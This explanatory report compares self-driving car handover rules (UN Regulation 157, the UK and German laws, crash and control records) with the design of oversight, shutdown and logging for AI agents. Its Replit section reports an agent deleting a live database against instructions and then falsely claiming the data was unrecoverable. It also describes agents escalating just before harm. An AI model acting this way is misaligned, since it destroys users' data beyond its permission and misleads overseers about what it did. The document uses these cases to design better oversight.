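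Withdrawing the agent's credentials (its passwords and access keys) is the most reliable way to prevent further actions through its accounts. It resembles remote termination, which disables a vehicle's automated driving until somebody lifts the restriction. But if the deployer withdraws all the credentials at once, the agent can't release a lock or finish a half-written record. It is better to block new work first, leave enough access for the clean-up, and withdraw the rest after a few minutes. If the agent itself appears to be malfunctioning or under an attacker's control, the deployer should cut off all access immediately and have separate software or a person clean up. Jobs that the agent has already scheduled may run under another account, so the shutdown procedure has to cancel those too.

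A second person can take over the request when the first overseer doesn't answer. If each has a 90% chance of answering in time and their absences are unrelated, the chance that neither answers falls to 1%. But they may both be on the same flight or rely on the same messaging service. The second person also needs time to understand the task, so the agent must ask earlier. More contacts mean fewer unanswered requests, but the agent still needs a safe way to stop when nobody answers.

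**No restart without human input** is harder to enforce on a server than in a car. Companies often run software that restarts any program that stops, without checking why it stopped. Unless the deployer changes that setting, an agent could stop safely and be running again ten seconds later. The agent should restart only when a person has seen the reason for the stop and confirmed the problem is fixed. This can leave work idle overnight, so a deployer might allow automatic restarts after harmless interruptions, such as a brief loss of connection. Regulation 157 similarly allows a car to continue after an emergency manoeuvre.

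The agent should also have a rule for what to do if the overseer answers while it is stopping. A driver on a motorway can usually take over at once, but an overseer who interrupts an agent halfway through restoring a file could damage the file. The agent should therefore finish that short step before it hands over. The overseer still needs a way to halt a clean-up that is doing damage.

One outage can stop many agents at once. In October the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. If a model outage stops 300 agents and a person needs 10 minutes to review each stop, the reviews take 50 hours, or more than four hours for each of 12 overseers. The deployer should decide in advance which tasks the overseers review first, since an open financial position is more urgent than an unfinished report.

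### The Replit database deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows what happens when part of this preparation is missing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which contained records of more than a thousand executives and companies, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

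Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing anything.

In this case the agent acted without asking, so no escalation went unanswered. A safe stop after the deletion would not have restored the data, which was recovered from a copy that predated the deletion. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies, so it is less thorough than the Cruise investigations. But Lemkin and Replit agreed that the agent had deleted live data, and the remedy Replit chose does not depend on the agent's judgement.

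The agent's false report about the restore function matters as much as the deletion. An owner who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand, or overwritten data that could still be recovered. Deployers should give overseers recovery instructions that do not come from the agent, and test them by restoring a copy before the agent starts work. The agent should not have permission to delete the backups.

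### Stopping halfway through moving customer records

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old system to a new one, in batches of 100. The agent takes three seconds to copy and check each record. When a batch is complete, its new records become live and the old ones remain as read-only copies.

After 60 batches, and 40 records into the next, the agent notices that the new system is cutting digits off foreign phone numbers. It asks the overseer whether to continue, but nobody answers before the deadline. By then, staff have edited 150 of the moved records in the new system. The agent has held its work at the same point while it waited, and the deployer could have chosen any of these responses:

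| Response | State left behind | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 6,000 customers live in the new system and 4,000 in the old; 40 of the 4,000 also have a stray copy in the new system | None |
| Finish the batch, then pause | 6,100 live in the new system and 3,900 in the old; no stray copies, but possibly more damaged phone numbers | 3 minutes |
| Undo the batch, then pause | 6,000 live in the new system and 4,000 in the old; no stray copies | 40 seconds |
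| Undo the whole migration | All 10,000 live in the old system; the 150 edits are lost unless the agent copies them back | About 5 hours |
| Withdraw all credentials | The same as a freeze, but the agent can't remove the stray copies | None |

The times assume that deleting a stray copy takes one second and that moving a record back takes three.

Undoing the current batch is the best choice here. It removes the 40 stray copies, which staff could mistake for live records, without adding to the damage. Undoing the whole migration is riskier, though it sounds more cautious, because it endangers the 150 edits and keeps the agent working unsupervised for another five hours.

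Even this small clean-up deletes customer records, so the agent could do serious damage if it misidentified the batch. The database should give each copy a batch number and block the deletion of any live record. If the batch numbers are missing or don't match the agent's count, the agent should freeze instead. The stray copies would be a nuisance, but the agent would not risk deleting a customer's only up-to-date record.

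Smaller batches make the migration take longer but let the agent stop sooner. If the check at the end of each batch takes 20 seconds, 100 batches add 33 minutes to the migration. Batches of 1,000 would add less than four minutes, but the agent might have to delete up to 999 copies when it stops, which takes about 17 minutes. The shorter stop is probably worth the extra half hour, because the agent would need to reserve less time for it when deciding how early to ask.

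Once the stray copies are gone, separate software withdraws the agent's permission to change records, blocks any automatic restart and alerts a second person. Staff also need a notice, because they have to look up 6,000 customers in one system and 4,000 in the other. The stop report lists which system holds each customer's record and includes a warning that any of the 6,000 phone numbers that were moved may be wrong. The original numbers are still in the read-only copies.

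The next morning, a database administrator corrects the phone number field, tests it on a few foreign numbers and repairs the damaged records from the old copies. The administrator restores the agent's access only after that. Staff may have changed some of the remaining 4,000 records overnight, so the agent has to read them again from the old system before it continues with batch 61.

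## Recording who was in control

If a car crashes soon after a transition demand, the driver may say the car was still steering, while the manufacturer says the driver had taken over. Neither is neutral, and few people can reliably remember the order of events a second or two apart. Regulation 157 therefore requires each car it covers to have a control record, or DSSAD. Doherty (2021), co-chair of the UN expert group on vehicle data, says in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that the stored data should help establish what caused a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver.

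### What the car records

The control record is a list of events rather than a continuous recording. The United Nations text requires at least the following:

| Event | Detail |
|---|---|
| System switches on | None |
| System switches off | Cause: off switch, steering, accelerator or brake |
| Transition demand | Cause: planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver out of the seat or unbelted, system failure, brake, accelerator or indicator |
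| Car weakens or suppresses the driver's input | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Start only |
| Severe failure | Whether of the system or of the vehicle |
| Collision, or a trigger of the crash recorder | None |
| Lane change or deliberate lane crossing | Start and end, mainly if a collision or similar event follows within 30 seconds; aborted lane changes always |

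Each entry has a date and a time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version the car was running at the time. The entry for suppressed input lets an investigator check a driver's claim that the car ignored the steering wheel.

The four listed causes for switching off don't include the way a driver normally ends a transition demand, which is by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road. The car also doesn't have to store the gaze or head position it checked before handing over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157 special interest group status report to GRVA* (2022), the responsible UN working party adopted clarifications to the recording rules and sent them to a vote in March 2023, so later versions may be more complete.

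When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote, the working party was considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps, which it equated to six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. An ordinary automated drive produces three entries (on, demand, off), so the memory would last six months for someone who makes four or five such drives a day. A driver in stop-and-go traffic who generated 40 entries a day would start to lose data after about two months.

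The data must survive a crash as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests. Investigators must be able to read them through the car's diagnostic port, even if the main power supply has failed. The regulation also requires "adequate protection against manipulation", such as erasure, but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

The system can't be active without a working recorder, so a recorder failure during a drive normally leads to a transition demand. That handover may go unrecorded because the device that should log it has just failed.

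### The crash recorder and the 2026 rules

The control record shows whether the person or the system was driving, including on trips without a crash. It is separate from the event data recorder, or crash recorder, which UN Regulation 160 governs. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a crash recorder keeps data in a temporary buffer that it constantly updates. When a crash occurs, it saves the data, which show how the car moved and how the brakes and airbags behaved.

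Investigators usually need both the control record and the crash data. If a car has a device for each, investigators must be able to read the control entries from at least the 30 seconds before the crash recorder triggered, alongside the crash data. A car that has driven itself for an hour without incident may have no control entries in that period. The car must then supply the last time the system switched on or off since the engine started, because otherwise nobody could tell who was driving.

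The 2026 UN rules call for more than a list. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises recommendations that the record include departures from the operating limits, fallback responses, and continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around events such as collisions. The expert group has since moved this guidance into an annex of the new regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. TRL, a British transport research organisation, compares the device to an aircraft's black box, a comparison that fits the new rules better than Regulation 157.

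The most visible addition is a requirement to store images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the expert group agreed in April to make these images mandatory, and the parallel global regulation has the same interval. In a case like the Cruise crash, an investigator could use the images to see what the software had missed. But 7 seconds is shorter than the 10-second wait after a takeover demand in Regulation 157. If a driver took control 9 seconds after the demand began and crashed immediately, the images would not show the road when the demand began, unless the demand had also triggered a recording.

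The expert group has not yet decided whether automated vehicles also need their own crash recorder rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the group postponed the question in February because of the overlap with the control record. The group also did not settle the question of fire-resistant storage, which could matter in a battery fire.

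### The last second before impact

In 2022 the US regulator NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver assistance system hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. A record showing only who was in control at impact would attribute such crashes to the driver alone.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to supervise it throughout, regardless of the late switch-off. The pattern doesn't prove that Tesla designed the system to avoid blame, because Autopilot could also switch off late if it only then detected a situation it couldn't handle, or if the driver braked at the last moment. Whatever its cause, the pattern can make crash statistics misleading.

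NHTSA's 2021 order on crash reporting counts a system as engaged if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that switches off just before impact still counts. The rule also includes some crashes in which the driver had been steering for 25 seconds and then made a mistake. That is acceptable for reporting, where the only harm is an unnecessary report, but the same rule would be a poor way to decide who was at fault.

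Regulation 157's timestamps are too coarse to show exactly how long before a collision the driver took over. Suppose the record shows that the driver overrode the steering at 14:03:07 and that the car detected a collision at 14:03:08. Because the timestamps are in whole seconds, the true interval could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds, even if the clock is perfect. At 130 km/h, the driver could have taken over anywhere from the point of impact to about 70 metres before it. If two events have the same timestamp, the regulation requires the record to show which came first.

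An AI agent could produce the same pattern by escalating just before something goes wrong. In the earlier server disk example, if the agent had sent its first request at 14:39, one minute before the disk filled, the log would show a person nominally dealing with the problem when the shop stopped taking orders. The log therefore has to show when the agent first had the information that should have led it to ask.

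A fixed 30-second window would not work for agents because their actions can take effect much later. An agent might schedule a payment and finish its work on Monday, but the bank might not send the money until Thursday. A better rule would count the agent as involved if any of its actions contributed to the harm, however long ago it took them. To apply that rule, an investigator needs a log that links Thursday's payment to Monday's action, for example through a shared reference number.

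### Retention and access in German law

Under Regulation 157, national law governs access to the data and their availability. Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act requires the car to store its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the purpose is to establish whether the driver took over too late or the system malfunctioned.

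The minimum list in Regulation 157 does not include the satellite position. It can help an investigator match an entry to particular roadworks, but it also makes the control record a partial history of where somebody has driven.

Section 63a limits what others can do with that history. Authorities that deal with traffic offences can demand the data, but only as much as they need to establish who was in control in the case they are investigating. If the car was involved in an accident, its registered keeper must arrange for third parties to receive the data they need to make or contest a legal claim. Researchers can obtain anonymised accident data. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident.

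The practical arrangements took longer. When the bill was before parliament in 2017, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, objected in a statement published by the Deutscher Bundestag that the bill lacked clear data protection standards, and asked for the detailed regulations to come at the same time as the law. In *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019), the motoring club ADAC complained that nobody had settled where to store the data or how people entitled to it would get it. Section 63b authorizes the transport ministry to regulate storage and to protect the data when an owner sells the car.

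VCA, the United Kingdom's approval agency, asks about access to the control record before a car reaches the road. Its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a review in which the manufacturer must explain how to download the record and how long it keeps the data. Asking this early is sensible because a right to the data is little use if only the manufacturer has the tool to read them.

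### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also requires logs, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside that class. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events useful for identifying risks and substantial modifications, and for monitoring the system after its sale and during use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers.

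| | Regulation 157 | German Road Traffic Act | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A fixed list of events | Position and time at each handover, demand or fault | Events relevant to stated purposes |
| Retention | Until new entries replace old ones, subject to national law | Six months, or three years after an accident | As long as suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months |
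| Who holds the data | The car | The car, with the keeper arranging access for claims | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls |

The six months are a maximum in German law and a minimum in the AI Act. A short maximum is reasonable for cars because people usually notice a crash immediately, and a crash extends the period to three years. An agent's mistake may not be discovered until an annual audit, and a deployer that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then. Deployers of agents should therefore keep the control record for more than six months, even if they know of no incident.

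A provider could probably satisfy the general wording of Article 12 without recording who was in control at each moment. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act requires logs to include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. Such logs are much closer to a record of control, and a rule for agents could include the same requirements.

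### Which agent acted

A car has a number plate and a chassis number, but a company may run 50 copies of the same agent under one account. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to show where agents are used and who uses them. With an identifier, others can see that they are dealing with an agent and which one it is. An activity log records some of the agent's inputs and outputs. More detailed identifiers and logs reveal more but are more intrusive.

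*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others may need. An investigator could use it to find out whom to contact about an incident. An identifier for the model alone would be too broad for a control record, since two instances of the same model may have different overseers and permissions.

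An identifier shows which agent took an action, but investigators also need a log of the handover to tell whether a person had approved it.

### What ordinary logs leave out

Software companies typically log an agent's tool calls, errors and outputs so their engineers can find faults. In a dispute about a handover, three other pieces of information often matter more.

The first is what the overseer saw. A log may contain the agent's full reasoning and the original invoice, but the approval screen may have shown only a one-line summary. Cars have a simpler version of this problem, because Regulation 157 requires them to record the start of a demand but not each warning that follows. In May 2026 the UK transport department gave the UN expert group a paper on this, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The paper draws on a US crash investigation in which investigators could distinguish three alert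 stages: a 5-second stage, an 8-second stage, and a last one that told the driver to put their hands on the wheel.

Logs also rarely show whether the overseer read the request. Software can record that someone opened it, how long it stayed open and whether they scrolled to the end, but a person can do all of that without reading it. An answer that depends on the request's content is better evidence that they read it, though this too has limits, as the example below shows.

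The third omission is the permissions in force at the time. Companies usually keep them in a separate system and may change them without keeping the old version. If an administrator raises the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $10,000 on Wednesday, someone who checks on Friday will find nothing wrong with an $8,000 payment made on Tuesday. The log should record which version of the permissions applied to each action, and the deployer should keep a copy of every version.

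### A sample log

Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier example receives a request to pay $3,800 to a new bank account. The company allows one hour for an answer.

| | Time | Entry | Who decides on this payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Agent instance 0417 starts with software version 4.2 and permission set 17; a named clerk is on duty | Agent |
| 2 | 10:12:31 | Agent reads the invoice and an email with a new account number | Agent |
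| 3 | 10:12:40 | Agent submits the payment; the payment software blocks it because the account has changed | Nobody yet |
| 4 | 10:12:41 | Request goes to the clerk, with a deadline of 11:12:41 | Nobody yet |
| 5 | 10:36:41 | No answer; the alert system phones the clerk | Nobody yet |
| 6 | 10:41:05 | Clerk's account opens the request; the log stores a copy of the screen, with the old and new account numbers | Clerk |
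| 7 | 10:41:19 | Clerk's account enters the last four digits of the new number and approves the payment | Clerk |
| 8 | 10:41:20 | Payment software checks the approval against permission set 17 and releases this payment only | Clerk |
| 9 | 10:41:22 | Bank accepts the payment | Bank |
| 10 | 10:41:23 | Agent marks the invoice as paid | Agent |

The last column applies only to this payment. While the clerk decides, the agent may be processing 20 other invoices by itself, so a single on/off entry like the one in a car's log would be misleading. An agent's log has to record control separately for each decision.

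Two days later the real supplier says its account never changed, and the company finds it has paid a fraudster. The company can use the log to answer some of the questions that follow.

| Question | Answer from the log |
|---|---|
| Did the agent pay without approval? | No. The payment software held the money until someone used the clerk's account to approve it |
| Did the request disclose the changed account? | Yes. The stored screen has both numbers |
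| Could the clerk approve this payment alone? | Yes, if the company's copy of permission set 17 says so |
| Was the deadline too tight? | No. The clerk opened the request with over 31 minutes left, though the log doesn't show what other work was waiting |
| Did the clerk phone the supplier? | Unclear |
| Did the clerk give the approval personally? | Unclear. A colleague may have used the clerk's computer |
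| Did the agent's summary mislead the clerk? | The wording is in the stored screen, but someone has to judge it |

The most important unclear point is whether the clerk made the phone call. The clerk was supposed to get the last four digits from the supplier by phone. Only 14 seconds passed between opening the request and approving it, which is too short for a call, but the clerk may have called earlier, after the first alert. The digits don't show whether the clerk called, because they were also on the screen and on the fraudulent invoice. The company's phone records could show whether anyone called the number on file, though not what they said. If those records are missing too, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

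An ordinary log would probably contain little more than the blocked payment, the approval and the release, which would make the clerk look solely responsible. The stored screen also lets an investigator tell whether the request was fair. If the screen had shown only the agent's statement that the supplier had confirmed its new details, the clerk would have a much better defence.

### Keeping the log reliable

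In the sample, only entries 2 and 10 need to come from the agent. The payment software, the alert system and the bank can supply the others. Having these other sources matters because an agent's account of its own work may be false, as in the Replit case. An agent should be able to add to its log, but not change or delete entries.

The deployer may also want to change the log, especially if it expects a lawsuit. A common protection is to have software give each entry a short code calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's code. If someone later alters entry 6, the codes from there on no longer match. The deployer could recalculate those codes, so it should send the latest one to an outside party, such as an auditor, every day. The auditor can then detect a change without seeing the entries.

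The log should also record when information is missing. Regulation 160 requires the crash recorder to report a failed sensor as failed, which prevents anyone from mistaking a gap for a normal reading. Likewise, if the log can't save a copy of the clerk's screen, it should record that failure. A deployer could also block approvals until the copying works again.

A car can use one clock for all its entries, but an agent's log may combine times from a bank, an email provider and several servers. If the bank's clock is three seconds slow, the log can show the bank accepting a payment before the payment software released it. Giving the payment the same reference number in every system and numbering its steps preserves their order even when the clocks disagree.

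### Privacy and the right to see the log

A full log of an agent's work can be more intrusive than a car's control record. It may contain customers' letters, colleagues' salaries and how many seconds a clerk spent on each request, which an employer could misuse, like data from readiness checks.

A company can limit the harm by separating the control record from the content. Ten short entries per handover take up about two kilobytes, so a company with 100 handovers a day would need about 220 megabytes for three years of them. It can keep those entries for a long time, restrict access to the screens and documents, and open them only if there is a dispute. Regulation 157 has a similar safeguard. If national law requires it, the data that investigators read out with the crash recorder must show how many seconds before the crash each event occurred instead of the date and time.

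The separation causes a problem when harm takes a long time to appear. If the company deletes the screens after a year and discovers the fraud after 14 months, it will know that the clerk approved the payment but not what the clerk saw. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, it makes sense to keep the screens for as long as the entries.

The people who most need a log often don't have it. The German parliament's research service notes that limited access to system data makes it harder for insurers that have paid for a crash to recover the money from the manufacturer. An agent's deployer usually holds the log, and the developer may hold part of it, but an unpaid supplier or a customer who has lost data has none of it. Section 63a offers a workable model because it requires the car's keeper to arrange access for people with a claim, but only to the data they need. A similar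 rule for agents would give the supplier the log entries about its invoice, but not the rest of the deployer's accounts.

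## Assigning responsibility before, during and after a handover

A control record can show that the car was steering when it hit somebody, but who should pay for the injury or face prosecution depends on national law. The UN vehicle rules cover only how the car and its manufacturer must perform.

### What the UN rules leave to each country

Regulation 157 requires the active system to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions and to follow the traffic rules of the country it is in. A manufacturer that does not meet these requirements can lose its approval. The regulation does not cover compensation or criminal charges, and the United Nations text leaves each country to decide how drivers may behave while the system is on.

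The draft 2026 rules also leave out liability. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the areas the draft covers as the driving itself, interactions with users, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release.

Road traffic treaties do not settle who answers for the driving either. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which was an obstacle to cars that drive themselves. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), from eight governments, proposed what became Article 34bis. Under this article, a car that is using an automated driving system satisfies the requirement if it complies with the technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the country whose domestic law is met, so no country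 has to accept such cars because its neighbour does. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that the article does not make the system the driver.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to users while the system is driving. The UK's 2024 Act mostly follows this principle, with one important exception.

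### The driver's immunity in the United Kingdom

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, protects the user-in-charge once the authorisation regime is in force. Under section 46, a person is the user-in-charge only while they are in the vehicle and an authorised feature of the right kind is on.

Under section 47, such a person does not commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven, such as running a red light, speeding or causing death by dangerous driving. The immunity also covers the car's signals and lights, but not the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge can still be guilty of an offence.

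The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) point out that many traffic offences are strict liability, which means a prosecutor does not have to prove fault. Without the immunity, a court could convict someone of speeding because their car misread a sign while they were watching a film.

*Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, an overview by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the user as not liable for any loss or damage the car causes. Section 47 is narrower because it refers only to offences, a term that section 52 extends to conduct that leads to a penalty charge. Claims for compensation follow separate rules.

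The Act cannot list every traffic offence, so section 50 lets the government clarify by regulation how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge. Until the government does so, courts will have to decide unclear cases.

### What happens when the deadline passes

The immunity continues throughout the transition period, even if the person ignores the demand. Under section 48(1), it ends when the period ends. The Department for Transport explains that the driver is then responsible for what happens if they fail to take back control when properly asked.

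The demand is "properly" made only if it complies with the vehicle's authorisation requirements, including those on perceptibility. If a car's only signal were a chime, a deaf driver could argue that no valid demand had been made and that the immunity had never ended.

Under section 48(2), the driver also keeps the immunity if the car breaches its duty to deal safely with a missed takeover and that breach leads to the offence. For example, if a driver slept through the takeover request and the car swerved across two other lanes instead of slowing down in its own, the driver would not be guilty of dangerous driving.

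After the user-in-charge loses the immunity, a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of other laws, but it does not treat them as having caused the vehicle's behaviour if they did not. The obvious charge is careless driving, on the grounds that a careful driver would have responded to the demand. It is less clear how courts will treat strict liability offences after the deadline.

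### Problems that the driver inherits

A driver who takes over in time may find that the car has already created a problem. It may be going too fast for a bend, or be so close to the vehicle in front that nobody could stop in time.

Under section 47(3), the driver remains immune if the offence results from something the vehicle did while driving itself. The driver loses this immunity if the offence also results from their own conduct after taking over, and that conduct falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

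The phrase "in the circumstances" lets a court consider that the driver had been in control for only a second. It does not set a grace period, though, and the protection will be harder to apply as time passes. Half a second after the takeover, the car's position is almost entirely the result of the system's driving. After 20 seconds, a careful driver would have had time to slow down, so excessive speed is probably the driver's fault.

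### Duties that stay with the driver

The user-in-charge still has to make sure that the car is insured and roadworthy, that its load is secure and that children are wearing seat belts. They are also still responsible for tolls and for where the car is standing once they choose to leave it. The Department for Transport adds that they must stay awake and in the driving seat, and may not use a mobile phone.

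If the only person in the car climbs into the back while a feature that needs a user-in-charge is driving, they commit an offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills somebody. The same maximum sentences apply to someone who switches the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. A driver who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions also loses the immunity.

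The driver can fulfil all of these duties without watching the road, and most of them arise before or after the journey. Overseers of AI agents could have similar duties, such as checking before a task starts that the agent has the right files and permissions, while the deployer would answer for what the agent does with them.

### Who has to prove what

Drivers who rely on the immunity in a criminal case must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. They must also prove that no valid takeover demand had expired, unless they rely on the car's failure to deal safely with the missed takeover. In English criminal law, a defendant who must prove something normally has to show that it is more likely than not.

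The burden is much lighter under section 48(2), where the driver needs to produce only enough evidence to raise the possibility that the car failed to respond safely. The prosecutor then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This makes sense because drivers can hardly know whether a braking routine met its technical requirements, whereas they do know whether they were asleep.

Section 51 leaves drivers to show who was in control, and they will usually need the control record to do so. If the record is missing, a driver could lose the immunity even though the car was driving. The section does not require drivers to prove that they drove well after taking over.

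If the government suspends a feature's authorisation and a driver could not reasonably be expected to know, section 51 preserves the driver's immunity as if the suspension had not happened.

### The company behind the system and the insurer

Someone else must answer for the driving when the user-in-charge does not. Section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorisation to have an authorised self-driving entity, which will typically be the carmaker or the software developer. This entity is listed in a public register and must have a good reputation and sound finances. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally.

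Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, another law firm's summary, describes this company as primarily responsible for offences while the feature is on. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the Act calls it a "traffic infraction", and the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company faces criminal charges mainly for matters such as withholding safety information or giving false information, not for the driving itself.

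This substitution has an advantage, because a change to the software can prevent the same mistake in every car that runs it, while a driver's conviction affects one driver. But a family whose relative was killed may find that nobody has committed the offence of dangerous driving, however badly the car drove.

Injured people should not have to wait while the driver, carmaker and software supplier argue about fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victims first when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the driver or the manufacturer. Victims still have to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but they don't have to show which part of it failed.

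### Germany and France

Germany retains the traditional roles. Under its Road Traffic Act, the person who switches the system on is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must be ready to take over without delay if the system signals them to or if obvious circumstances require it. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries regardless of fault, up to a maximum amount, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault.

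French law is closer to the British Act. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, French law relieves the driver of certain responsibilities for manoeuvres the system performs, subject to the driver's duty to take over and to exceptions for directions from emergency services or the authorities. Responsibility returns to the driver if the transition period ends without a takeover. Unlike the British Act, the French highway code makes the manufacturer criminally responsible if its fault leads to a death or injury while the system is in control.

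A country can compensate victims reliably without creating a new legal status for the driver. In Germany, an older strict liability rule already does most of what the UK's 2018 Act does. The main reason to give the person in the driver's seat immunity is fairness to them.

### One crash at five moments

Suppose a car is driving itself on a British motorway while the driver watches a film. Because of roadworks, it demands a takeover, with a transition period of 10 seconds. The car drifts out of its lane and seriously injures a motorcyclist riding alongside. The cases considered here differ only in whether the collision happens before, during or after the handover.

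| When the car hits the motorcyclist | Is the driver immune? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One minute before the demand | Yes | The system was driving |
| Six seconds into the demand | Yes | The transition period had not ended |
| One second after the deadline, before the car starts to stop | Probably | The immunity had normally ended, but the car probably failed to deal safely with the missed takeover |
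| During the safe stop | Probably | The same |
| Half a second after the driver takes over in time | Yes, unless careless driving after the takeover contributed | The car created the danger |

The insurer pays first in all five cases. It might dispute the last because a person was steering, but the 2018 Act also covers accidents that the automated vehicle only partly caused. The government can act against the self-driving entity in each case, since the car left its lane while driving itself.

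The driver is much worse off if the car meets every requirement. Suppose nobody takes over, so the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes gently in its lane, and a motorcyclist runs into it from behind. Section 48(2) does not help the driver, because the stop complied with the authorisation. A driver who slept through the demand to take over could be charged with careless driving.

This is the exception to the FIA's principle. The system is still steering and braking during the safe stop, but the person in the seat may be criminally responsible for the result. A defender of the Act would reply that the driver's offence is failing to take over, rather than anything the car did. That is fair for somebody who chose to nap, but less fair for somebody who took 11 seconds to respond because they had a laptop on their knees. The person's legal position therefore depends heavily on the length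 of the period.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compared this to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

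A fallback rule could easily let a company build a system that fails in difficult situations, add a request that the person take over, and blame the person whenever the request comes too late to be useful.

The best-known test of the idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

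| Time relative to the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification keeps changing, and the system fails to predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system recognises the danger, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms delays its response by one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | A warning sounds and the car begins to slow down |
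| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h), so it covered less than four metres between the warning and the impact. Nobody could have prevented the collision by responding to that warning.

But the operator's job was to watch the road all the time, not to wait for a warning. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the investigators linked her distraction to her mobile phone. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for its weak safety assessment, poor oversight of its operators and failure to guard against the complacency that automation causes. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one.

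The legal consequences fell mostly on the operator. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe case supports Elish's argument only in part, because the operator was at fault and could have acted differently. But it does show that a person's fault can be much easier to prosecute than a company's, even when investigators find that both contributed. A camera recorded the operator looking at a screen at a particular moment, while Uber's contribution consisted of many decisions about staffing and software that different people made over months.

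### How far the British design answers the objection

Drivers of authorised cars have fairly strong protection. They may look away from the road, and they are not guilty of an offence if the system drives badly. Section 47(3) would protect somebody who grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before an impact. A company could not avoid scrutiny by switching its system off at the last moment, because the drift, or the failure to see a pedestrian, happened while the system was driving.

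The Act also provides for investigators whose purpose is to learn from incidents, with no role in assigning blame. The Department for Transport says they could report, for example, that a driver did not brake until five metres before the collision. Such a report could also state when the car first detected the obstacle, since giving only the braking distance would seem to accuse the driver.

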